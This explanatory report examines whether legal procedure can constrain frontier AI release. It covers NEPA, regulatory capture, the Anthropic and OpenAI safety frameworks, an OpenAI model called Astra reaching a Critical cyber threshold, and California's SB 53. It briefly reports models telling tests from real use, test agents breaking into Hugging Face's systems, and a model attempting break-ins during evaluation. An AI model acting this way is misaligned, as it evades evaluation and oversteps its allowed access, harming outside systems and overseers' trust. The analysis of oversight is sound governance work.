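# Can legal procedure constrain the release of frontier AI when the developer controls the system?

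## What legal review of AI release is, and who controls what

Legal review of AI release is the set of steps the law requires before and after a company decides to put an AI model to use: notice to a public authority, evidence about what the model can do, written reasons, outside examination, and a right of appeal. Lawyers call these steps procedure, as distinct from rules on what the decision must be. The models in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, which statutes usually identify by the amount of computation used to train them. Very few companies make them, and Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number in the United States at five to ten.

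The developer is the company that trains a frontier AI model and holds its weights, the numbers that make it work. It normally also holds the test results and sets the release timetable, and it has often written its own safety rules. This raises the worry that any review of its decisions will be a formality. How serious that worry is depends on what the developer controls and when.

### From training to release

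The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international bodies, divides the development of a general-purpose model into stages. In the first stage, the developer gathers and filters data. These choices affect safety, since filtering can, for instance, keep a model from learning about biological threats. Companies usually disclose little about their data. They have legitimate reasons, such as protecting trade secrets, but nondisclosure can also hide the use of unlicensed material.

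Pre-training comes next and takes weeks or months of computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces the model's weights, and anyone without them can run the model only if the developer gives access. An outside laboratory cannot build its own copy instead, because a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

During post-training, the developer alternates between training and testing the model until the results meet its own specification. This process, which takes place inside the company, produces much of the evidence a reviewer would want. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so pre-deployment tests could miss dangerous capabilities. A developer may therefore be wrong about its model even with all the available evidence, and a duty to share that evidence would not solve this problem.

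Deployment means putting a model to use. A developer can release the model to the public, offer it to selected customers, or use it within the company (internal deployment). Internal deployment can begin long before a public release or go on without one, and leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. A law that applies only at release does not cover these systems.

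The developer also chooses how people get access to the model. If customers use it through an online service, the company keeps the weights and can restrict the service or shut it down, either by choice or under a court order. If the company publishes the weights for download, nobody can recall the copies. Developers keep updating models after release, so the version an authority examined may not be the one on sale a few months later.

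As of February 2026, there was no established pre-release check on a developer's own judgement of how much risk is acceptable. The developer made that judgement under commercial pressure, since a firm that delays a model for more testing can lose customers to a less careful rival.

### The legal tools

Legislators who want to change this have five main tools, the lightest of which is a duty to disclose. A statute can require developers to publish a safety framework, which states the capabilities a developer treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, most without being legally required to. Disclosure leaves the release decision with the developer and relies on customers, journalists or legislators to react.

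Enforced self-regulation goes further. In *Enforced Self-Regulation*, the criminologist John Braithwaite (1982) proposed that each company write its own rules of conduct, that the government ratify them, and that breaking them then be an offence. An internal compliance group would check that the rules were followed, and its director would have to report to the authorities if management ignored the group's findings. *Enforced Self-Regulation* also describes partial versions already in use in aviation, mining and pharmaceuticals. In delegated certification, a closely related arrangement, a public authority lets a manufacturer's own staff certify compliance on its behalf.

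There is a good case for letting AI companies write their own rules, subject to ratification and legal enforcement. A company knows its technology better than any ministry does and can revise its rules as the technology changes, whereas major legislation takes years and the best systems improve from month to month. Ratification is the weak point. If the law skips it and punishes companies only for breaking the rules they wrote, the safest choice for a company is to write undemanding rules.

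In an independent audit, an outside body examines whether the developer has complied with a statute or with its own framework. The developer can limit what the auditor finds by restricting what it sees. External testers of AI models often have limited access, but they can still notice things that insiders have missed.

Licensing forbids an activity until a public authority approves it, as with the sale of a new drug. A developer must therefore wait for approval before release, whereas under the other tools it can generally release first and argue later.

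Liability, finally, comes after harm, when a court decides whether the developer must pay. It can shape conduct in advance if the developer expects to lose. Bengio and colleagues doubt that existing liability law fits AI well, because victims will struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice and responsibility is spread over the developer, the firms that build applications on the model, and the users. One bill can combine several tools. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and would have allowed the state's attorney general to sue.

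### Procedure and substance

A duty to disclose is procedural because the developer must show its reasoning but may then make whatever decision it likes. A licensing requirement is substantive if the authority must refuse a model that fails a fixed standard, and procedural if the authority need only follow the proper process when considering each application.

The best-known American example of the difference is the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to prepare a detailed environmental impact statement before any major action that significantly affects the environment. In the 1980s the Forest Service wanted to permit a ski resort on Sandy Butte, an undeveloped mountain in Washington State. Its officials found that private building around the resort could worsen the valley's air and shrink the winter range of its mule deer. Four organisations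 sued, and an appeals court held that the agency had to work out measures against these harms before granting the permit. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the agency in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989).

The Court held that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". If the Forest Service had studied the effects properly, it could have approved the resort even if that meant losing the entire deer herd. The justices contrasted this with the Endangered Species Act, which restricts outcomes by requiring agencies to make sure their actions are not likely to jeopardise the survival of a listed species.

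The U.S. Supreme Court thought the required steps were "almost certain to affect the agency's substantive decision", because officials must consider the consequences before they commit resources, and the public sees the study and can object. Lower courts had enforced those steps strictly from the start. LSU Law's *Major NEPA Cases* summarises one of the first rulings, in which the judges treated the statute's policy goals as flexible and its procedural duties as much less so.

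Over the following decades, this strictness made the procedure more powerful than its text suggests. Two attorneys at the Pacific Legal Foundation, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), complain that lower courts had turned NEPA into a substantive statute "oftentimes fatal to federal projects". Lawyers for mining interests, in Bloomberg Law's *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction, Courts Should Listen*, blame NEPA reviews and lawsuits for a 17-year delay at an Alaskan gold mine. These writers wanted a weaker statute and had reason to stress its burden, so the 17-year figure may overstate the procedure's power. Even so, their accounts make it hard to conclude that the procedure had none.

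In May 2025, however, the Supreme Court held 8–0 that courts owe agencies substantial deference in NEPA cases, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). In his opinion, which the law firm Rieders Travis reproduces, Justice Brett Kavanaugh describes NEPA as "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock".

NEPA covers federal agencies, not private firms that release software, so it is a useful comparison for AI but not a remedy. A duty to study risks does not require anyone to choose the safer option. It can still delay a project for years if courts have the power to find the study inadequate and stop work in the meantime, and if judges are willing to use that power.

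### Regulatory capture

Somebody has to run the procedure, and that somebody may come to serve the industry. Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the interest of the regulated industry, by the industry's own action. The idea owes its fame to an article of 1971 in which the economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation and that the regulation works mainly for its benefit. (He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there, as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out.)

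Stigler argued that industries usually want prohibitions from the state more than cash, above all prohibitions that keep out rivals, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. His example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938. The same reasoning lies behind the fear that licences for frontier models would protect the companies that already make them. Yet Stigler also thought procedure limits an industry's gains, because safeguards take time and money (he cited an estimate that federal review had raised the price of interstate gas by 5 to 6 percent) and the political process lets outsiders into decisions that the industry would rather make alone.

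In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that an industry's benefiting from a rule is not enough to prove capture, though observers often treat it as enough. In their view, anyone alleging capture should offer an account of the public interest that others could refute, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. They give the example of an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the commission that supervised the railroads, because it could be made useful to them. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it shows only that one interested man expected capture.

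The hard part of the test is identifying the public interest. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring it from the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld, so that capture means policy that favours the industry over the statute's intent. This works less well for frontier AI, because without a statute there is no standard to apply, and where the companies helped shape the first statute, whether it reflects the public interest is disputed.

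Carpenter and Moss concede that their demand for proof of intent may miss real cases. Engstrom (2013) describes an older, looser conception of capture as a structural problem. When a few parties have large stakes and everyone else has small ones, the few organise more easily and tend to win, even without a plot. On that view, a handful of AI companies facing a diffuse public would be suspect from the outset. Carpenter and Moss's stricter test seems better for judging a particular law, because the structural view would count against nearly all regulation of concentrated industries, good or bad. The stricter test is also easier to act on. Much capture is weak, meaning that the regulation still does more good than having none, and the sensible response is to repair it.

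The test also shows why industry expertise in rule-making is not by itself capture. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, draw on a model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty. When a subject is so complex that regulators depend on firms for specialised information, the rules may favour the firms even though the regulators are pursuing the public interest. Those rules may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation. AI closely fits this description. Company engineers will take part in rule-making because they know how the models behave, so their presence does not establish motive.

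Two subtler forms of capture are harder to rule out. In what Moss and Carpenter call cultural capture, regulators adopt the industry's view of the world until they sincerely mistake its interest for the public's. In what they call corrosive capture, firms work to weaken the rules they face, which Moss and Carpenter think is now more common than seeking rules that keep out rivals. Critics can therefore accuse an AI company of capture whether it lobbies for licences or against them, but each accusation needs its own proof.

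### The argument from control

Even a perfectly honest regulator might fail to constrain a party that controls the system. The argument that procedure cannot bind such a party has four premises, and none of them requires regulatory capture.

The developer can influence whether and when review happens. If the law applies at release, the developer can use the model internally for months beforehand. If it applies above a certain amount of training computation, the developer can stay below the threshold. SB 1047 set that threshold at 10^26 operations, and Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, would almost certainly have escaped it. They would rather apply the duties to the company, for example based on its yearly spending on AI research. This would be harder to avoid, because a company can delay a release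 far more easily than it can limit its size.

The developer also supplies the evidence, so a reviewer sees what the company chose to measure and hand over. The developer has less control over that evidence if an auditor has real access, employees can report problems safely, or a court can order the company to produce its files.

If the standard for review is the developer's own safety framework, the developer can rewrite it before a model that would breach it arrives, and developers do revise these frameworks. Fixing the standard by statute or requiring public approval for changes removes this problem, but both give up some of the flexibility that made self-written rules attractive.

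Lastly, the developer can release the model and pay the penalty, which is still profitable if the fine is smaller than the profit from releasing on time. An order to withdraw the model, or damages that grow with the harm, would be harder to absorb.

The conclusion drawn from these premises is that procedure records the developer's decision without constraining it. NEPA is a counterexample to the strongest version of this argument. The Forest Service also chose when to act, studied its own project and made the decision, yet litigation in the lower courts delayed agencies in the same position for years, and they could not proceed in defiance of a judge. Control over timing and evidence is therefore not enough to establish the conclusion, which also depends heavily on whether the developer can tolerate the penalty for defying a court. However, the comparison overstates how well procedure would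 constrain a developer, because a public agency has to publish its study and answer objections, while a developer's files are private unless a law requires disclosure.

Each premise describes a particular legal arrangement and may be true of one arrangement but false of another. To show this, we ask five questions about each legal tool: who writes the standard, who holds the evidence, who decides, what triggers review, and what follows a breach. The question of who decides corresponds to none of the premises, but it is the one that distinguishes licensing from all the other tools. Actual laws combine these tools, so the answers below describe each one in its simplest form.

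| Tool | Who writes the standard | Who holds the evidence | Who decides on release | What triggers review | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Legislature for what to publish, developer for safety itself | Developer, apart from what it publishes | Developer | A date or event in the statute | Usually a fine |
| Enforced self-regulation | Developer, with or without public approval | Developer | Developer | A suspected departure from the developer's rules | A penalty for breaking those rules |
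| Independent audit | Legislature, auditor or developer | Developer, which shares some with the auditor | Developer | Usually a schedule | An adverse report, and a penalty only if a statute adds one |
| Licensing | Legislature or public authority | Developer, until it applies | Public authority | The developer's application | A bar on release, and penalties for ignoring it |
| Liability after harm | Legislature and courts | Developer, until a court orders it to produce files | Developer | Harm, and a lawsuit | Damages, sometimes an order to stop |

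## Company safety frameworks: rules that developers write and revise themselves

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar documents. Anthropic's policy is the best place to check whether developers tend to rewrite their own rules before a model would breach them, because the company has revised its framework more often than any other and has explained its reasons at length.

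### From threshold to decision

Anthropic's policy began as a set of promises to adopt stricter safeguards if a model turned out to have a dangerous capability that the company had named in advance. Each set of safeguards had a number, called its AI Safety Level (ASL).

For biological weapons, for example, an ASL-2 model may give instructions for making one, but unreliably and in no more detail than a web search would. An ASL-3 model could significantly help a person with basic technical knowledge to make or use one. Staff test each new model to see which description fits. If it meets the ASL-3 description, the company must add protections: classifiers (programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones), limits on access, and better security against theft of the weights. The company then decides whether to release the model. If the protections were not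 ready, the policy in force in early 2025 called for a stopgap, such as weakening the model or postponing its release.

Anthropic had to apply these rules under pressure in February 2025, according to a Bloomberg account that Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) summarises. Members of the safety team warned chief executive Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. The model was about to launch, rivals were releasing theirs, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He still held the release for more tests. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

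Anthropic wrote the threshold, ran the tests, held the results and made the decision itself, and a breach would have damaged only its reputation. The rule still had some effect, since it gave the safety team a recognised reason to stop a launch. In its announcement of the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) also says the policy pushed it to build better classifiers, which it needed before it could activate ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. This is a self-assessment, but it is plausible because engineers respond to launch requirements whoever writes them.

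Testing has proved the weakest step. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not establish that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic says it has applied the stricter safeguards when in doubt. A less cautious developer with the same policy and results could have chosen not to.

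### The promise to pause

Anthropic described its early policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean the company would stop if its safeguards fell behind its models.

Williams and Freund, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the promise to pause always had an exception. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that an imminent global catastrophe was likely, and AI could help in defence. The second version of the policy set a much lower bar, under which Anthropic might reduce its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent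 protections, though it would then also press the US government to act. From that point the promise depended on the behaviour of the least careful competitor. Anthropic did not correct the many people who still thought the promise was unconditional.

Version 3.0, which Anthropic published on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own commitments are fairly modest and mostly preserve existing protections, such as ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Its recommendations for the industry are more demanding and include security strong enough to keep state-backed hackers from stealing model weights. Anthropic says it will work towards these but does not promise to meet them alone. Under the old policy, it started from strict safeguards and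 could relax them if competitors did less, whereas it now starts from a lower level and will strengthen its safeguards if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

To compensate, Anthropic took on new duties to explain itself. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the overall danger from its models and gives its reasons for proceeding. The reports also cover internal models that pose significantly more risk than the public ones. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security and alignment. Anthropic publicly grades its progress on these goals but does not treat them as binding. If a decision to proceed relies partly on the argument that a model adds little to existing risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The trust is a group of outside trustees who help choose the board.

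Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem. Catastrophic risk depends on what every frontier developer does, so a company that stops alone falls behind less careful rivals and loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Some of the higher safeguards may also be impossible for any company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

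The other reason was that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could oblige it to adopt very expensive safeguards or to pause. Any rule that lets a developer decide when its own burdensome obligations begin has this problem. Anthropic responded by making the obligations less burdensome. An outside body could have made the judgement without the same motive, but Anthropic argues that no well-established organisations exist to do broad outside reviews.

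Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version but came to view it more favourably. They describe three choices Anthropic had if its safeguards fell short. It could keep the promise and pause, which would let rivals pull ahead. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to understate the risk its model added. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they think was the best choice. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, and that it committed to trying to match a competitor's more effective protections where the cost is comparable.

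Williams and Freund's objections are still serious. A pause would have been a credible signal that the danger was real and might have moved governments to act. A report that concludes the risk is too high and then justifies deployment will not have that force. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken their own without adding any reports. If only regulation can solve the collective action problem, as Anthropic argues, the company should campaign for regulation harder than it does. Williams and Freund would also have liked more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for the safety goals or board approval before the company deploys models above a certain capability.

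The new reports rely mostly on Anthropic's own account of itself. Outside review is mandatory only if a model is both "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and Anthropic judges that it has significantly redacted the report. A third party checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures. Version 3.0 makes Anthropic's reasoning easier to see but gives the company more control over the release decision.

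### Counting the changes

Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its framework, but the announcement did not list every change. Measuring how common such omissions are requires comparing successive versions of a framework line by line, whereas most researchers had graded frameworks at a single date. In the most thorough of these studies, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers against 65 criteria. They noted that without a change log, an outsider cannot tell whether a developer is adapting its framework or weakening it.

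Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured this in *Silent Revision*. Zhu collected the public versions of safety frameworks from all twelve developers that had published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The corpus has 43 framework texts, nine companion documents and the developers' published explanations of their revisions. Seven developers had at least two versions to compare. In nine cases, a developer had changed a file's text but kept the same address or version label.

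Zhu tracked 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A commitment is any statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice, whether with "must" or only with "may". Zhu recorded whether each one stayed the same, became stronger or weaker, disappeared, moved to another document, or appeared for the first time. A change counts as material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold, who must act, how strongly the wording binds, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a test result.

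Zhu then asked what a person would learn from reading only the developer's account of the revision. A change is announced if that person would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without giving the direction or substance. It is silent if the account does not identify it at all. The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

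strict rate = (silent changes + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Developers published an account of the changes for eight of the twelve pairs. The other four pairs all belong to xAI, which published none. The eight pairs contain 392 material changes. The accounts omitted 118 of these completely (silent changes) and indicated only roughly where to find another 134 (partially announced changes). The strict rate, which counts both groups, is therefore 64 percent, and the lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 30 percent.

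The undisclosed changes can matter a good deal. Google DeepMind defined a threshold for AI-accelerated research as progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, and gave a doubling as its example. It later deleted the example and replaced the dates with "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access. The next version of its framework replaced that promise with a discretionary clause on third-party testing, and none of the twelve items in its change log mentioned this. Anthropic's move to version 3.0 made 86 material changes, 27 of them undisclosed even on the lenient reading. One of these removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

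Longer explanations did not help much. Anthropic's explanations of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words. Itemising seemed to help, since the strict rate tended to fall as developers listed more separate items, although eight pairs are too few to be sure. The most reliable remedy was a redline, a copy with every edit marked. Anthropic has published one for most of its revisions but not for version 3.0, the largest. Zhu checked the redline for version 3.1 and found all five material changes marked. With only the company's two prose summaries, two of the five would have been silent on the strict reading.

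Most changes to existing commitments loosened them. Zhu found 306 material changes in the twelve pairs, excluding newly added commitments, and 230 of them, or 75 percent, weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. Developers also added 173 commitments, and if these count as changes, the share that loosened something falls to a little under half. The measure also gives every commitment the same weight, so deleting a trivial promise counts as much as dropping a promise to pause. Still, existing commitments got weaker more often than stronger, both overall and in nine of the twelve pairs.

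Developers also seemed less forthcoming about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, 70 percent of weakened commitments went without a full announcement, against 52 percent of strengthened ones. This difference is the least secure of Zhu's results. On the lenient reading the figures are 33 and 30 percent, so the gap on the strict reading comes from how vaguely developers described the changes they did mention. The sample also has only 54 strengthened commitments, and changes within one revision are not independent of each other. Zhu infers no motive, since the people who write change logs may be more enthusiastic about new measures.

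The coding also has limits, because Zhu was the only human who coded the commitments. Claude models, made by one of the companies in the corpus, did the first pass and the reliability checks, and Zhu, who had written the coding rules, settled the disputed cases. Two further Claude models recoded a sample of fifty commitments. When they classified changes as announced, partially announced or silent, their agreement with Zhu's codes was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, below the usual minimum of 0.667. Most disagreements were between announced and partially announced, which affects the strict rate. The lenient rate is also uncertain, because Zhu moved 84 changes from silent to partially announced when re-examining the disputed codes. Either rate could be several points off, and without figures for other regulated industries nobody can say whether 64 percent is unusually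 high.

Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change to their frameworks and state whether it loosens or tightens them. The list would take developers little effort to produce, and auditors could use it, because an auditor who works only from the current text takes every earlier loosening as the starting point. The requirement would not stop a developer from weakening its framework.

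### OpenAI's pause over Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a voluntary document much like Anthropic's policy. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends safeguards. Company leaders accept or reject them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

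Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches High capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment. If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. A critic complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be.

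The 2025 version also gave OpenAI more discretion. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously refused to release any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The actual clause is narrower, letting OpenAI lower its safeguards only if it confirms that a rival has released such a system without comparable protections, finds that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change, and stays more protective than the rival. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

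The Critical threshold remained theoretical until 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached it. A model at that threshold could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

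Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a broader slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored, an ongoing demand in addition to the delays.

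OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it formally classified Astra as Critical and, in the same announcement, judged the safeguards sufficient for release (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It supported this judgment with its own tests. Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful requests in a test of attempts to get round its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, which tempted a model to break into surrounding systems instead of solving its task, Sol tried to break in 56 percent of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

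This is the clearest case of a framework slowing a company, but the framework was only part of the cause. OpenAI attributes the two-week training pause to an incident shortly before, when agents in one of its cyber tests broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The threshold led to the tighter controls on Astra itself.

OpenAI's conduct also did not quite match its written rule. After the two-week pause it continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, though the rule required it to halt further development of a Critical model until the safeguards had been specified. It labelled Astra Critical only after it had built the safeguards and restarted its largest run. It had, however, begun restricting work on Astra while still unsure whether the model was Critical, which was earlier than a strict reading required. Either way, OpenAI decided when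 the obligation to halt began. In 2025 the company had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August it was still planning the revision, and it then classified Astra under the 2025 definition.

A developer can change the people who apply its safety rules as easily as it can change the rules. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved Preparedness, its central risk-assessment team, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). OpenAI denied the report and said that research leaders for each type of risk now reported to its head of safety. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the new arrangement is stronger or weaker.

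### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic slowed down a few months later, although it had dropped its promise to pause. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews to estimate that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall pace and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

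Version 3.0 defined that threshold as a model able to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Crossing it commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap, which are not binding. A "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely is only a recommendation for the industry. The previous policy had a lower threshold, a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher, and crossing it would have required a written case that the company had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic's early declaration fits its argument about incentives, since a company has less reason to deny crossing a threshold when doing so has few consequences. But the declaration appeared in a document for investors, where omitting a known risk can bring legal liability, so the framework may not be the reason Anthropic made it.

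On 30 November, Amodei announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said no particular incident had prompted the delay. He called it substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he promised to extend it if safety progress by January was not good enough. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

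Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. The blog also reports that Anthropic's listing documents of 26 October had already mentioned a decision to delay pre-training by more than a month. This makes the delay more believable, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. It also means Anthropic chose to delay before declaring the threshold met, so the declaration cannot have triggered the delay.

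The delay did not visibly hurt the company either. Its shares closed almost 16 percent higher on the day of the announcement, though an index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi raises a more basic objection to Amodei's hope that responsible conduct by a leading company will push its rivals to copy it. He argues that a company that races in order to set an example also gives its rivals a reason to race.

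Six weeks of work on alignment and weight security could still be valuable, but Anthropic alone will decide in January whether that work is good enough for training to start.

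## California's SB 53: a law that enforces the developer's own framework

Since 1 January 2026, California law has required the largest developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The act comes close to the enforced self-regulation that Braithwaite proposed, except that no public authority ratifies the rules. The company writes them, and the state's attorney general can sue if the company breaks them.

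### What the statute requires

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), distinguishes two groups of companies. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic information at release and report serious incidents, but the act's civil penalties apply only to large ones.

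A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

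The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The developer describes its approach to each, and the legislature set no minimum standard. According to *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis written for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

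A developer must review its framework at least once a year and may change it at any time. If a change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and the developer need not list what it altered. Zhu found that developers' own accounts of their revisions left out 30 percent of material changes entirely.

When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer may publish the report on the day of release, and a system card (the technical document that companies already publish with new models) is enough. No official reads the report first, so the duty can delay a launch only by the time needed to write it.

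SB 53 partly covers internal deployment, which most release rules miss. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, and the office must protect them. The act gives the office no power to order a developer to stop using a model.

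Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 fell outside these rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

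The whistleblower rules are the strictest part of the act. A developer may not punish employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can order the employer to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. These rules could bring out evidence that the developer would otherwise keep to itself, but an engineer with other duties who finds a problem by chance has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

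### The price of a breach

A large developer is liable for a civil penalty if it fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about its risks or its compliance, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

The smallest company that can face this penalty has just over $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum is less than 18 hours of that revenue. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, it is about 53 minutes' worth. Revenue is not profit, and a court might count several violations in one release because the act does not define where one violation ends and the next begins. Even so, if a launch is worth hundreds of millions of dollars, a developer could treat the fine as a small cost of releasing on time.

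The act provides for court orders to protect whistleblowers, but the only remedy it mentions for a breach of the framework is a financial penalty. The attorney general might seek a court order under another law, but SB 53 does not require a developer that breaks its framework and pays the penalty to withdraw the model.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 succeeded a much stronger bill, SB 1047, by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training began, including the ability to shut the whole system down, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors and give the attorney general unredacted records on request. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have written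 guidance and updated the rules on which models were covered.

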